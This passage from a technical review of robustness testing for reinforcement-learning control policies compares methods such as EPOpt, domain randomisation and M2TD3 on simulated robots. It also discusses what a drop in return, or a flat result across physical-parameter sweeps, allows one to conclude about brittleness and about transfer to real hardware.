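| Acrobot | 73 / 67 | 73 / 65 | 69 / 65 |
| Pendulum | 100 / 90 | 32 / 0 | 77 / 55 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 / 41 | 95 / 39 | 99 / 53 |
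| Hopper | 11 / 2 | 40 / 10 | 81 / 21 |

On CartPole, A2C succeeded in every episode on the default and random versions and still reached 94% on extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO succeeded in 86% of default episodes, but only 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. The agents that scored 40% had trained on the same range they were tested on, so unfamiliar settings can't explain the loss. Either some of those hoppers are hard for any policy, or 15,000 episodes were too few to learn to control all of them. EPOpt-PPO reached 81% in the same range, which makes the second explanation more likely.

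In MountainCar, extreme settings can be easier than moderate ones. A2C and PPO both did better on extrapolation than on interpolation there. When Packer and colleagues mapped the returns of agents trained on the default version, returns were highest where the push was strong. A strong push takes the car up the hill in far fewer steps than the time limit allows, and large parts of the extreme version have a strong push. A high extrapolation score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a policy tolerates changed physical parameters.

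In videos of HalfCheetah, agents trained on the default version ran with a fairly level body, while those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and could recover after falling on their faces. In the more extreme settings, they also took shorter, stiffer steps, which made the robot slower but apparently harder to topple. This suggests that agents trained on varied physics learn to tolerate the changes rather than adapt to them. They perform worse at the default setting as a result, which a success rate for walking 20 metres doesn't measure.

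### Training on the worst episodes

EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation) trains a policy on the settings where it does badly. In Packer and colleagues' version, each round has three steps:

1. Run 100 episodes with the current policy, each with a newly drawn setting.
2. Keep the 10 episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Give only those 10 to PPO or A2C for the update.

The first 100 rounds, however, use all the episodes. Training lasts 150 rounds, or 15,000 episodes, so EPOpt concentrated on bad episodes only in the last third, when it learned from just 500 episodes.

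Much of EPOpt-PPO's lead over PPO comes from Pendulum, where PPO without memory never learned the default task and scored zero. That score reflects a failure of training and doesn't measure how well PPO copes with changed physics. Without Pendulum, EPOpt-PPO's lead shrinks from 11 points to 2 on extrapolation and from 15 points to 8 on interpolation, with nearly all of those 8 points coming from Hopper. On the default version, again without Pendulum, PPO leads by 94% to 82%.

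EPOpt seems to help on the walking robots. On Hopper, it doubled PPO's success on interpolation, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. The gains on extrapolation were smaller and less certain, at about 1.9 standard errors on HalfCheetah and 1.4 on Hopper. On CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, EPOpt-PPO mostly did about as well as PPO or a little worse.

The extrapolation score is also an odd test of EPOpt. In two of the score's three pairs, the agent trains at a single setting, so EPOpt has no difficult settings to pick out, and the 10 worst episodes are those with unlucky starts or actions.

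EPOpt failed almost completely with A2C. Packer and colleagues conclude from the pattern across tasks that EPOpt needs continuous actions, which Pendulum and the two robots have. Infrequent updates could be another cause. In their experiments, ordinary A2C updates its networks every 5 to 15 steps, but EPOpt-A2C updates them only after 100 complete episodes. This would explain why EPOpt-A2C succeeded in only 2% of episodes even on the default versions. Infrequent updates affect PPO less if it goes over each batch several times, as it normally does.

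### Why learning to adapt did poorly

RL² tries to produce an agent that works out the setting as it acts. Its network has memory, and at each step it receives the current state, the previous action, the previous reward and a signal for whether an episode has just ended. Each training trial consists of two episodes with the same setting. The agent can find out how the robot responds in the first episode and use what it has learned in the second. The success rates in the table count only the second episode, so RL² had an episode of preparation that the other methods didn't need.

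It still did worse than plain A2C on average, partly because networks with memory were hard to train. PPO's success rate on the default versions fell from 78% to 27% when it used one. But A2C didn't have this problem, so memory alone can't explain RL²-A2C's results.

RL²-A2C did worse on interpolation with more episodes per trial, reaching 65% with one episode, 46% with two and 41% with five. A2C with memory, which differs from one-episode RL²-A2C only in lacking its extra inputs, reached 72%. Longer trials give the agent more information about the setting, but the network must also learn from longer sequences, and on most tasks this outweighed the extra information.

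RL²-A2C's one clear success was Pendulum, where it scored 82% on extrapolation, but A2C without memory scored 90%. Like Amago's result on the reversed cart-pole, these scores show only that a particular method didn't learn to adapt within its training budget, so adaptation could still be useful.

### One converged policy, four simulated bodies

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, published a suite of tasks that reproduces common difficulties of real machines, such as delays, broken sensors and changed physics. A tester can change these constants:

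- On the cart-pole, the pole's length and mass and the damping of the hinge and slide.
- On a two-legged walker, the length of the thighs and torso, the damping of the joints and the friction of contacts.
- On a four-legged robot, the length of the shins, the density of the torso, joint damping and contact friction.
- On a humanoid, joint damping, contact friction and the size of the head.

To find out which constants matter, they first used D4PG to train agents without any of these difficulties. D4PG is a refinement of DDPG whose critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. They then changed one constant at a time and ran the converged policy again. Performance changed with the constants, and "in many instances" the policy failed completely. The paper plots performance for each constant but gives no numerical thresholds, and it reports this sweep for only one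 algorithm.

The researchers used the sweep to choose constants for a second experiment, in which the physics changed from episode to episode during training. On the four-legged robot, the shins could grow from their default of 0.25 to 0.3 in the mildest version and to 2.0 in the hardest. In some runs each value was drawn at random, while in others it rose gradually to its limit and then jumped back, like a machine that wears out and is repaired. Wider ranges slowed learning on all four bodies, both for D4PG and for DMPO, a quite different algorithm.

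Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took these scores from the last episodes of training, so the second experiment doesn't test frozen policies. It does show that agents can need more training when the parameters vary, so comparing methods after a fixed amount of training can make varied training look more limited than it is.

### Average and worst case in RRLS

RRLS, the 2024 suite described earlier, provides one of the more detailed comparisons on walking robots. Zouitine and colleagues compared TD3 trained at the default setting, domain randomisation, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP. They used the suite's three-parameter sets and an evenly spaced grid of settings, with ten seeds per method and five million training steps per agent.

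All five methods use TD3 with the same network size. Each cell shows the average return over the mesh, followed by the lowest return.

| Robot | TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 / −124 | 7,501 / 20 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,651 / 960 | 4,198 / −745 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 / −546 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 207 / −212 | 1,389 / −819 |
| Hopper | 733 / 69 | 1,688 / 245 | 1,193 / 274 | 276 / 170 | 340 / 6 |
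| HumanoidStandup | 100,533 / 64,577 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 92,972 / 48,318 |
| Walker | 2,965 / 114 | 4,611 / 1,318 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 2,493 / 360 | 1,501 / 16 |

Domain randomisation had the highest average return on every robot, while M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on every robot except HalfCheetah. The trade-off was sharpest on Ant, where domain randomisation had an average return of 7,501 but a return of only about 20 at the worst point on the mesh. M2TD3's average on Ant was a quarter lower, but its worst-case return was 2,323.

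The spread between seeds makes several of these rankings uncertain. In the worst case, M2TD3 leads domain randomisation by nearly ten standard errors on Ant and 1.8 on Walker, but by well under one on Hopper and HumanoidStandup. Domain randomisation's worst-case lead on HalfCheetah is also well under one standard error. Its lead on the average is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but could be due to chance on Walker and HumanoidStandup.

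Zouitine and colleagues suggest that preparing for the worst case helps little on HalfCheetah because the robot is well balanced whatever its mass or friction. But TD3's return on this task still fell to −546 at its worst setting, so the robot's build doesn't keep every policy from doing badly.

The suite also has Inverted Pendulum, a version of the cart-pole with pole masses from 1 to 31 and cart masses from 1 to 11. The reported runs don't include it because they used three-parameter sets, and this task has only two parameters to vary. The results therefore can't show whether the methods rank the same way on the cart-pole as on walking robots.

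#### How M2TD3 learns the worst setting

M2TD3 (max-min TD3) gives its critic the setting as an additional input. The critic's prediction Q(s, a, ξ) is the return it expects after action a in state s if the physics has the setting ξ. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The adversary moves ξ, within the uncertainty set, in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s), ξ).
2. The policy changes its weights in the direction that raises Q(s, π(s), ξ) at the setting the adversary has found.

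For a walker that slips easily, the first update would lower the friction, and the second would train the policy to walk on a slippery floor. The policy receives only the state, so testers can freeze it and run it like any other. The critic needs the true setting during training, which a simulator can supply.

Training of this kind tends to make policies too cautious. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, trace the caution to the freedom of the adversary, which can pick a new setting at every step. In the case of a pendulum, the rod could be long and heavy at one moment and short and light at the next. In a sweep the setting stays fixed for the whole episode, so a policy trained this way gives up return to guard against changes that the test never makes. Their remedy limits how far the setting can move from one step to the next:

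‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖ ≤ L.

A small L suits slow changes such as wear. The researchers tried giving agents the true setting, the previous state and action as a clue to it, or only the current state. They report that their method balanced performance and robustness better than earlier methods when the physics changed gradually, and was no less robust in the usual tests.

#### Opponents that prepare an agent for the wrong change

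RARL had a better worst case than TD3 on all five robots, but a lower average on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On HalfCheetah it averaged 207, compared with TD3's 2,351. RARL also learned more slowly than the other methods on Walker and settled only near the end of training, so a longer run might have helped.

NR-MDP's opponent alters only the agent's actions, not the masses or the friction. Zouitine and colleagues also tested the trained policies against their training opponents. NR-MDP's HalfCheetah policy scored 10,990 against its own opponent but averaged 1,389 on the mesh of changed settings. For Hopper, the figures were 3,140 and 340. These policies had learned their tasks and could withstand the disturbance they had trained for, but this helped them little when the body or the floor changed. The comparison is imperfect because some settings on the mesh may be hard for any agent,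 but domain randomisation still averaged more than four times NR-MDP's score on the HalfCheetah mesh.

### Physics that changes while the agent learns

The experiments with Robust Gymnasium, the 2025 library, resemble a sweep but test something different. Gu and colleagues trained agents with OMPO, a method for learning while the physics changes. On Ant they varied gravity between its normal value and double that, and the wind between 0.8 and 1.2. On Hopper they varied the lengths of the torso (listed range 0.3 to 0.5) and foot (0.29 to 0.49). OMPO did significantly worse on both robots than with constant physics.

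Because these changes were present throughout training, the lower curves reflect at least two effects. A robot under double gravity may be unable to reach as high a return as one under normal gravity, and learning is slower when the robot keeps changing. Training a separate agent at each gravity would help distinguish these effects. The results are learning curves from three seeds, with no table of returns.

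For two tasks with a robot arm, the researchers changed the scene instead. They varied the distance to a door together with the height of its handle, and the position of an object to lift together with its colour. RSC, a method designed to withstand such misleading correlations, kept a steadier return than two other robust methods but was slow to train.

The library's tests of trained policies added noise but did not change masses or lengths. PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell quickly when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 disturbed its observations or actions, and it fell further if the policy had trained without noise. These tests are closer in design to a frozen-policy sweep, but the noise changes at every step.

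### Planning added after training

Most robust methods change how the agent trains. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, leaves the trained networks as they are and changes how the agent picks its actions. It starts from agents trained with MBPO, an algorithm that also learns a model of the task, meaning a network that predicts the next state and reward. All training takes place at the default setting. At each step of the test, the agent then plans as follows:

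1. It uses the learned model to imagine the next few steps for many possible sequences of actions, starting from what its policy would do.
2. After each imagined step, it shifts the predicted state a small distance in the direction that most lowers the predicted future return.
3. It stops imagining when several copies of the model disagree too much about what comes next.
4. It acts on the sequences that still turn out well, then plans again from the next real state.

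On Hopper, the agent might plan for landing with its torso tilted slightly further forward than the model predicts, and choose a hop that would not make it fall even then. A heavier torso could cause this error, so the plan allows for it even if nobody specified torso mass in advance.

The tests changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and the joint damping and gear ratio of Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. These parameters were changed individually and in pairs. In every case the planning agent lost less return than the unmodified agent. The gains are shown only as curves, so their exact size is hard to state.

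In further tests, planning without the pessimistic shifts in step 2 often gave no benefit on Hopper, though it accounted for a good part of the gain on Reacher. Without the stopping rule in step 3, the planning agent did worse on Reacher than the original policy, because it relied on the model in situations the model had never learned. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, shift sizes from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, while 0.12 was too pessimistic and reduced performance.

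The researchers adjusted the shifts and the stopping rule by hand until they gained no further robustness, which implies that they watched the perturbed results while tuning. The planner is also too slow to control Hopper in real time. On a fast graphics card, each decision took 0.015 seconds for Reacher, which fits within the 0.02 seconds between actions in Gymnasium's version. Each Hopper decision took 0.09 seconds, about eleven times the 0.008 seconds that Gymnasium's version allows. The Hopper timing is also for plans of 20 steps, whereas the experiments used 40.

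### Gravity and friction at the piano

In OmniPiano (November 2026), Xu and colleagues trained PPO to play the piano with simulated hands while they disturbed six things: the actions, the readings, the reward, gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting position of the hands. Each disturbance came in three sizes, which were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for gravity and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the friction coefficient.

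Changes to the actions and to the position of the hands did the most harm, while changes to gravity and friction were generally less disruptive. This ranking depends partly on the sizes of the changes tested. The largest shift of a hand was 50 mm in one direction, about the width of two white keys, whereas the largest change in gravity was about 15% of its normal value, which would be mild on the cart-pole too. The results therefore suggest that piano playing tolerates small errors in gravity, but they do not show what a large error would do.

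The changes also seem to have been present during training, with evaluations at regular intervals, so this too tests learning under disturbance. The same applies to a test on *Für Elise* with three hands, where PPO performed worse as the researchers combined more kinds of disturbance.

In another of their experiments, two agents shared control of four hands, and noise disturbed the agents' readings of the hands and keys. The noise barely changed their reward, but their F1 score fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The F1 score combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the agents pressed. The reward also gives credit for fingertips that come close to the right keys, which probably explains why it hardly changed. A tester who recorded only the reward would have concluded that the noise did no harm.

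### Whether training on varied settings is enough

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied settings generalise better than methods designed to improve generalisation. If that is right, a practitioner can randomise the simulator and run PPO or A2C, without needing most of the methods in the literature on robust training.

Their own results support the weaker claim that ordinary algorithms were the safer choice in 2018, since they rarely failed outright, but weren't better than the best specialised method. Three of the four specialised combinations did far worse than A2C, mainly because they failed to learn the tasks. The fourth, EPOpt-PPO, beat A2C on interpolation by 85% to 77%, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. A2C was ahead on extrapolation by 64% to 59%, but that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, and two of the three success rates it is based on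 come from agents trained at one setting.

The claim holds up well in RRLS when the measure is average return, as expected, because domain randomisation trains for the average over the same range that the test covers. On worst-case return, M2TD3's advantage is firmly established only on Ant. If a user scores each method there by a weighted mix of its average and lowest returns, domain randomisation scores higher until the lowest return has a weight of about 46%. This favours domain randomisation for a robot that will meet ordinary variations and can be picked up when it falls, and M2TD3 for a robot that a single fall would destroy.

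Xu and colleagues found something similar when the actions or the reward contained random errors. Ordinary SAC performed about as well as A2P-SAC, which trains against an opponent that alters the actions. It also did better than SCPO and EPPO, two methods intended for changing physics. The comparison didn't change gravity or friction, so it can't show that SAC would also match these methods under such changes.

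Hopper is the clearest exception. In Packer and colleagues' experiment, PPO trained on the random version succeeded half as often as EPOpt-PPO trained on the same version. In RRLS, domain randomisation had the best average on Hopper and roughly matched M2TD3 in the worst case. Both results can be right, because Packer and colleagues counted robots that walked 20 metres, while the RRLS scores are total rewards for agents trained with a different algorithm.

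Almost all of this evidence concerns settings inside the training range. RRLS tests domain randomisation and M2TD3 only on the range they trained on, so it can't show how either would cope with a heavier load than the designers expected. The extrapolation scores from 2018 come closer to measuring that. The best on the walking robots were 53% on HalfCheetah and 21% on Hopper, both from EPOpt-PPO.

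## What a drop or a flat result allows one to conclude

Calling an agent brittle because its return falls somewhere on the grid requires premises that the sweep itself doesn't test. So does expecting the agent to perform well on a real machine because its return stays flat.

### From a drop to a brittle agent

Calling an agent brittle implies that it should have done better. The argument from a drop in return to that conclusion has four premises:

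1. The expected return really is lower at the perturbed setting.
2. The score measures the same achievement at both settings.
3. Another policy could have earned more at the perturbed setting.
4. The agent fell short because of how it was trained, and not because it couldn't tell which setting it was in.

Enough seeds and episodes can establish the first premise. The others can fail even when the drop is large and certain.

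A score can drop because no controller could succeed under the changed parameters. With no push at all, for example, even a perfect policy loses about 460 points. The task can also become harder but still be possible. Benjamins and colleagues note that changing a single constant may lower an optimal agent's return. The score may also change while the behaviour stays the same, as when a heavier robot walks equally well but incurs a larger energy penalty.

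### Comparing the agent with a specialist

To test the third premise, researchers can train a specialist at the perturbed setting and compare its return there with the agent's. The specialist gap is

J(specialist at ξ, ξ) − J(π, ξ).

Benjamins and colleagues define a similar "optimality gap", the best possible return minus the policy's return, averaged over the settings of interest. When the best possible return is unknown, they suggest using the specialists' return instead. In their cart-pole test with varied pole lengths, a single general agent finished about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists did.

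Suppose a frozen cart-pole agent scores 500 at the nominal setting and 300 at each of three perturbed settings. The numbers are invented.

| Perturbed setting | Frozen agent | Specialist | Drop from nominal | Specialist gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cart | 300 | 480 | 200 | 180 |
| Weak motor | 300 | 310 | 200 | 10 |
| Long pole | 300 | 250 | 200 | −50 |

The drop is 200 points in every row. With the heavy cart, at least 180 of those points were achievable. With the weak motor, the specialist scored hardly any better than the tested agent, so the task may be harder. With the long pole, the specialist scored lower than an agent that had never seen a long pole, so the specialist didn't learn the task well and its score is useless as a reference.

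Such weak references do occur. Zhao and colleagues trained PPO on Walker with varied mass, friction, gravity and wind, and tested it on settings drawn from the same distribution. That agent averaged 2,985, while PPO trained only at the nominal setting averaged 3,229. This reference agent was trained on a range of settings instead of a single one, but its result also shows that training under the test conditions doesn't guarantee a better policy.

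The comparison is therefore much better for proving brittleness than for ruling it out. The best possible return is at least as high as the specialist's, so a clear positive gap shows that the frozen agent could have done better. A gap near zero may mean that the setting is hard or that the specialist is bad. To tell which, a tester can train more specialists for longer, tune them at that setting, and start some of them from the frozen policy's weights. The tester then needs to evaluate the best specialist on new episodes, because its earlier score was used to select it. For the cart-pole, the tester can also use the equations of motion to check whether recovery was possible.

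Changes in the score mostly cancel in the gap between the specialist and the frozen policy, because the same reward rule scores both. Some of the change can remain if the specialist exploits that rule. For example, a specialist trained on a heavy robot might learn to walk slowly to save energy, which would produce a positive gap even if the frozen policy walks well.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. A grid of ten masses by ten lengths, with ten seeds per setting, requires 1,000 training runs for the specialists, compared with ten for the policies under test. Training specialists at a few settings is usually enough, including some where the return hardly fell. The same specialists can serve as references for every method tested on that grid.

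### Narrow training or missing information

A specialist has the advantage of meeting only one setting, so it never has to work out which one it is in. If two settings require different actions in the same state, no memoryless policy can match both specialists, however well it was trained. In that case, the gap is due to missing information. But there may also be a memoryless policy that does well at both settings, and ordinary training may have found one that works only at the nominal setting. Researchers usually call this overfitting.

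An experiment with two more agents can separate the explanations. Both are memoryless and train on a mixture of the nominal and the perturbed setting. The "informed" agent receives the true setting as an input, and the "blind" agent doesn't. The specialist gap then splits into three parts, with every return measured at the perturbed setting:

J(specialist) − J(π) = [J(specialist) − J(informed)] + [J(informed) − J(blind)] + [J(blind) − J(π)].

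If the specialist scores 480, the informed agent 470, the blind agent 450 and the frozen agent 300, missing information accounts for about 20 points of the gap between the specialist and the frozen agent, and narrow training for 150. If the blind agent had scored only 320, the two figures would be reversed. The blind agent also has to do well at the nominal setting, since otherwise it has only improved at the changed setting by getting worse at the nominal one.

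The simple controller is a case of pure narrow tuning. On an endless track, raising k₁ from 15 to 25 lets it balance the pole on both the 1 kg and the 2 kg cart with no information about the cart's mass. The whole 430-point gap on the heavier cart therefore comes from the choice of k₁.

Trained networks can show the same pattern, as with swing-up agents that fail under dry friction until they train with it. Manrique Escobar, Pappalardo and Guida report in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robust Control in Robotic Applications* that one such agent had a return of −341 at a friction coefficient of 0.3. After training with friction, its return was −75 at that coefficient, −82 without friction and −79 at a coefficient of 0.8. Its network receives only the current state as input, so this single agent is enough to show that a policy can do well at all three values without being given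 the friction. The original agent's failure was due to its training.

How long the agents are trained can change the conclusion. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* trained cart-pole agents on three pole lengths and tested them on 301 lengths. Most of the agents that received the pole length passed an average return of 400 within 100,000 training steps. The agent that did not receive it needed more than 600,000 steps, but eventually generalised about as well. Someone who stopped at 100,000 steps would have attributed the gap to missing information, although longer training closes it.

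#### Robot arms that can't see their own faults

The missing information does matter for some changes. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five frozen policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, under eleven changes not visible in the camera images. These included a hidden payload, weakened joints, delayed commands and a controller that carries out only part of each command. On average, the policies succeeded in 27.8% of episodes with these changes. Without a change, the four policies in the main comparisons succeeded in about 86% to 98% of episodes.

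RoboAda leaves the policy's weights alone and corrects its commands during the episode:

1. The policy plans a short series of movements, and the robot carries them out.
2. A network trained on the unchanged robot looks at the resulting motion and works out which commands would have produced it on that robot.
3. RoboAda compares these with the commands it actually sent. It weighs three explanations for each direction of movement: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or the error depends on the robot's state, as when a load appears once the gripper closes.
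4. It adjusts the next commands according to how well each explanation has predicted the motion.

If the robot turns a command x into the motion ax + b, a planned movement p requires the command (p − b)/a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the robot moves half as far as it should, so RoboAda doubles the command. This correction raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9%.

Under changes in scale, shift and delay, the frozen policy succeeded in 29.2% of episodes, RoboAda in 77.9%, and an oracle that knew the true values in 82.9%. The tasks were therefore still possible and the policy's plans were still good, but the policy lacked the information needed to carry them out and a way to use that information.

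Retraining without the information helped much less. RobustVLA, a version of the policy π0 retrained to withstand disturbances, raised success under constant command errors from 43.5% to 56.1%, while RoboAda raised it to 83.0%. One of these errors was a shift drawn at random for each episode, in either direction, so no policy could cancel it in advance. RobustVLA's training may also have had other weaknesses, so this comparison shows the effect of the information less clearly than one between the same agent with and without it.

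### From a flat curve to a real machine

Suppose an agent scores 500 across a whole grid of cart masses and pole lengths. Expecting it to balance a real pole requires four further premises:

- The real machine differs from the simulator only in the parameters that were varied.
- Their true values lie within the tested range.
- They stay constant during an episode.
- The simulator is accurate at those values, and not just at the nominal setting.

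The curve also has to be flat at a good level of performance. The car policy's curve was flat, but the policy failed in about a fifth of its episodes at every setting.

#### A controller that worked only in simulation

Xu and Tran tested the first premise on a real cart-pole, although they didn't set out to study sweeps. They trained one neural-network controller on a detailed model of the laboratory machine and another on a linear model without friction. Both learned to balance the pole in their own simulator. The controller trained on the linear model also balanced it in a simulation of the detailed model, with the cart straying only slightly past the 0.2-metre limit.

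On the real machine, that controller failed in three of five runs, although nobody disturbed the pole or cart. The pole fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart left the track after about 4 seconds in another and about 30 seconds in a third. In the other two runs, the controller kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model kept the pole up and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14°.

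Xu and Tran suspect that the cause was cart friction, which their linear model left out. Their constants suggest that this friction was substantial. The motor resists the cart's motion with about 7.7 newtons for each metre per second, and friction adds another 5.4, so the model included less than 60% of the total resistance. Varying the masses and lengths in that model could not have revealed the problem, because the model had no friction constant to vary. Similarly, the swing-up agent handled a 25% increase or a 35% decrease in all its masses and its length together, but failed when friction was added.

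But friction can't be the whole explanation, because the controller still balanced the pole in the detailed model, which includes friction. The friction estimate may be wrong, or the controller may be sensitive to sensor noise, which Xu and Tran also consider.

A wider test in simulation did reveal the weakness. Xu and Tran estimated each controller's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it can bring the pole upright and keep it there. They simulated 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each. They counted a run as a success if the pole was within 0.05 radians of upright in the final second and the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the middle throughout the run.

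| Controller trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

The linear model made its own controller look much safer than the detailed model did. Testing the starting states only in the linear model would have given the 33% but would not have revealed the 20%. These percentages don't estimate the chance of success in normal use, because the starting states included speeds of up to 10 metres per second and Xu and Tran sampled many of the states around earlier successes. They also tested only one trained controller of each kind, so the results show that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

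#### Ranges that look wide

In a pilot test for RoboAda, making the objects 20 times heavier and cutting friction to a tenth left a frozen policy's success rate unchanged. The simulated objects weighed far less than real ones, from 5 to 136 grams with a median of 23, so the median object still weighed only 460 grams after the increase. At 100 times the original mass, or 2.3 kg for the median object, the success rate of Cosmos Policy, one of the five policies, fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. At 200 times it fell to 36.8%. Testers therefore have to check the range in kilograms against what the robot will lift, because a multiple of an unrealistic default means little.

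The flat result when only the objects' mass and friction varied also did not reveal other faults. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 95.0% of episodes on the unchanged robot, but in only 26.3% with added forces, payloads or weakened joints. On a simulated two-armed robot, another policy's success rate fell from about 81% to 13.8% when its joint targets were off by a constant 1.7 to 2.9 degrees.

#### Faults that come and go

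Real parameters can change during an episode, but this isn't always worse than a constant change. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues doubled the friction in every joint, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 28.3% of episodes. When friction rose from 1.5 times to twice its original value during the episode, it succeeded in 46.7%. An error in how the robot compensates for gravity cut success to 40.8% when always present, and to 69.2% when present only while the robot held something.

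A sweep at the worst constant value would have been the harder test in both cases. It may not be the harder test for a policy that identifies the setting early in the episode and then relies on its estimate. All these experiments took place in simulation, so they can show that a premise fails between two simulated robots, but not how large the errors would be on a real one.

### Whether simulated results predict hardware results

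The most direct support for the second inference would be a record of sweeps that predicted hardware performance. Several studies have compared simulated and real scores, and the simplest comparisons look encouraging:

- In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from a real scene ranked three robot policies in the same order as the robot did on both tasks. Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success.
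- *RoboLab* (2026) found the same order for four policies in its simulator and in real-world ratings.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results on a task of picking up objects.

Random ordering would rank three policies correctly one time in six, and four policies one time in 24. These studies also compare policies under standard conditions. A simulator can rank policies correctly under those conditions and still be wrong about how much each policy's performance drops with a heavier load.

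Rankings are less reliable for legged robots. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and ran ten of them on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the real robot.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) compared 13 policies for a humanoid robot that steps in place. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders agree and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation with the real ranking was below 0.25 for both an ordinary simulated test and one with an adversary pushing the robot. The policies came from late in training, when the reward had levelled off, so they may have been too similar to rank well.

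They then ran five policies on a real floor covered with foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs, and imitated the uneven ground in simulation by applying forces to the feet and ankles. The simulated and real rankings agreed perfectly when the score was close to the training reward, but the correlation was −0.3 when the score measured only torso steadiness. Whether the simulator predicted reality therefore depended on the score, since the policies and tests were the same. The simulated forces also made the joints move much more erratically than the real floor did, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that a simulator stays accurate away from its nominal conditions.

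The study closest to a sweep is *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition to swing up and balance a two-link pendulum. The competition gave each controller a simulated robustness score, the average of six success rates. One of the six came from varying the pendulum's physical constants one at a time, in 21 steps each. The others covered noise, delays, slow motors and random pushes. On the version with a motor at the middle joint, three controllers scored 0.69 to 0.75, and the fourth, MC-PILCO, scored 0.24.

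MC-PILCO was very robust to unexpected pushes on the real pendulum. But its team had retrained it on data from that machine, so the low score in simulation and the good result on hardware belong to different policies. The hardware test also used random pushes and kept the pendulum's masses and lengths the same, so it can't show whether the simulated sweep of constants was right.

None of these studies varied a physical parameter on a real machine, measured how a frozen policy's return changed, and compared the resulting curve with a simulated one. This would be fairly easy on a cart-pole. An experimenter could bolt known weights to the cart, run the same ten frozen policies at five masses in both the simulator and the laboratory, and compare each policy's loss of return at each mass. Playing back a fixed sequence of pushes at each mass, without a policy, would also show whether the simulator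 reproduces the heavier cart's motion.
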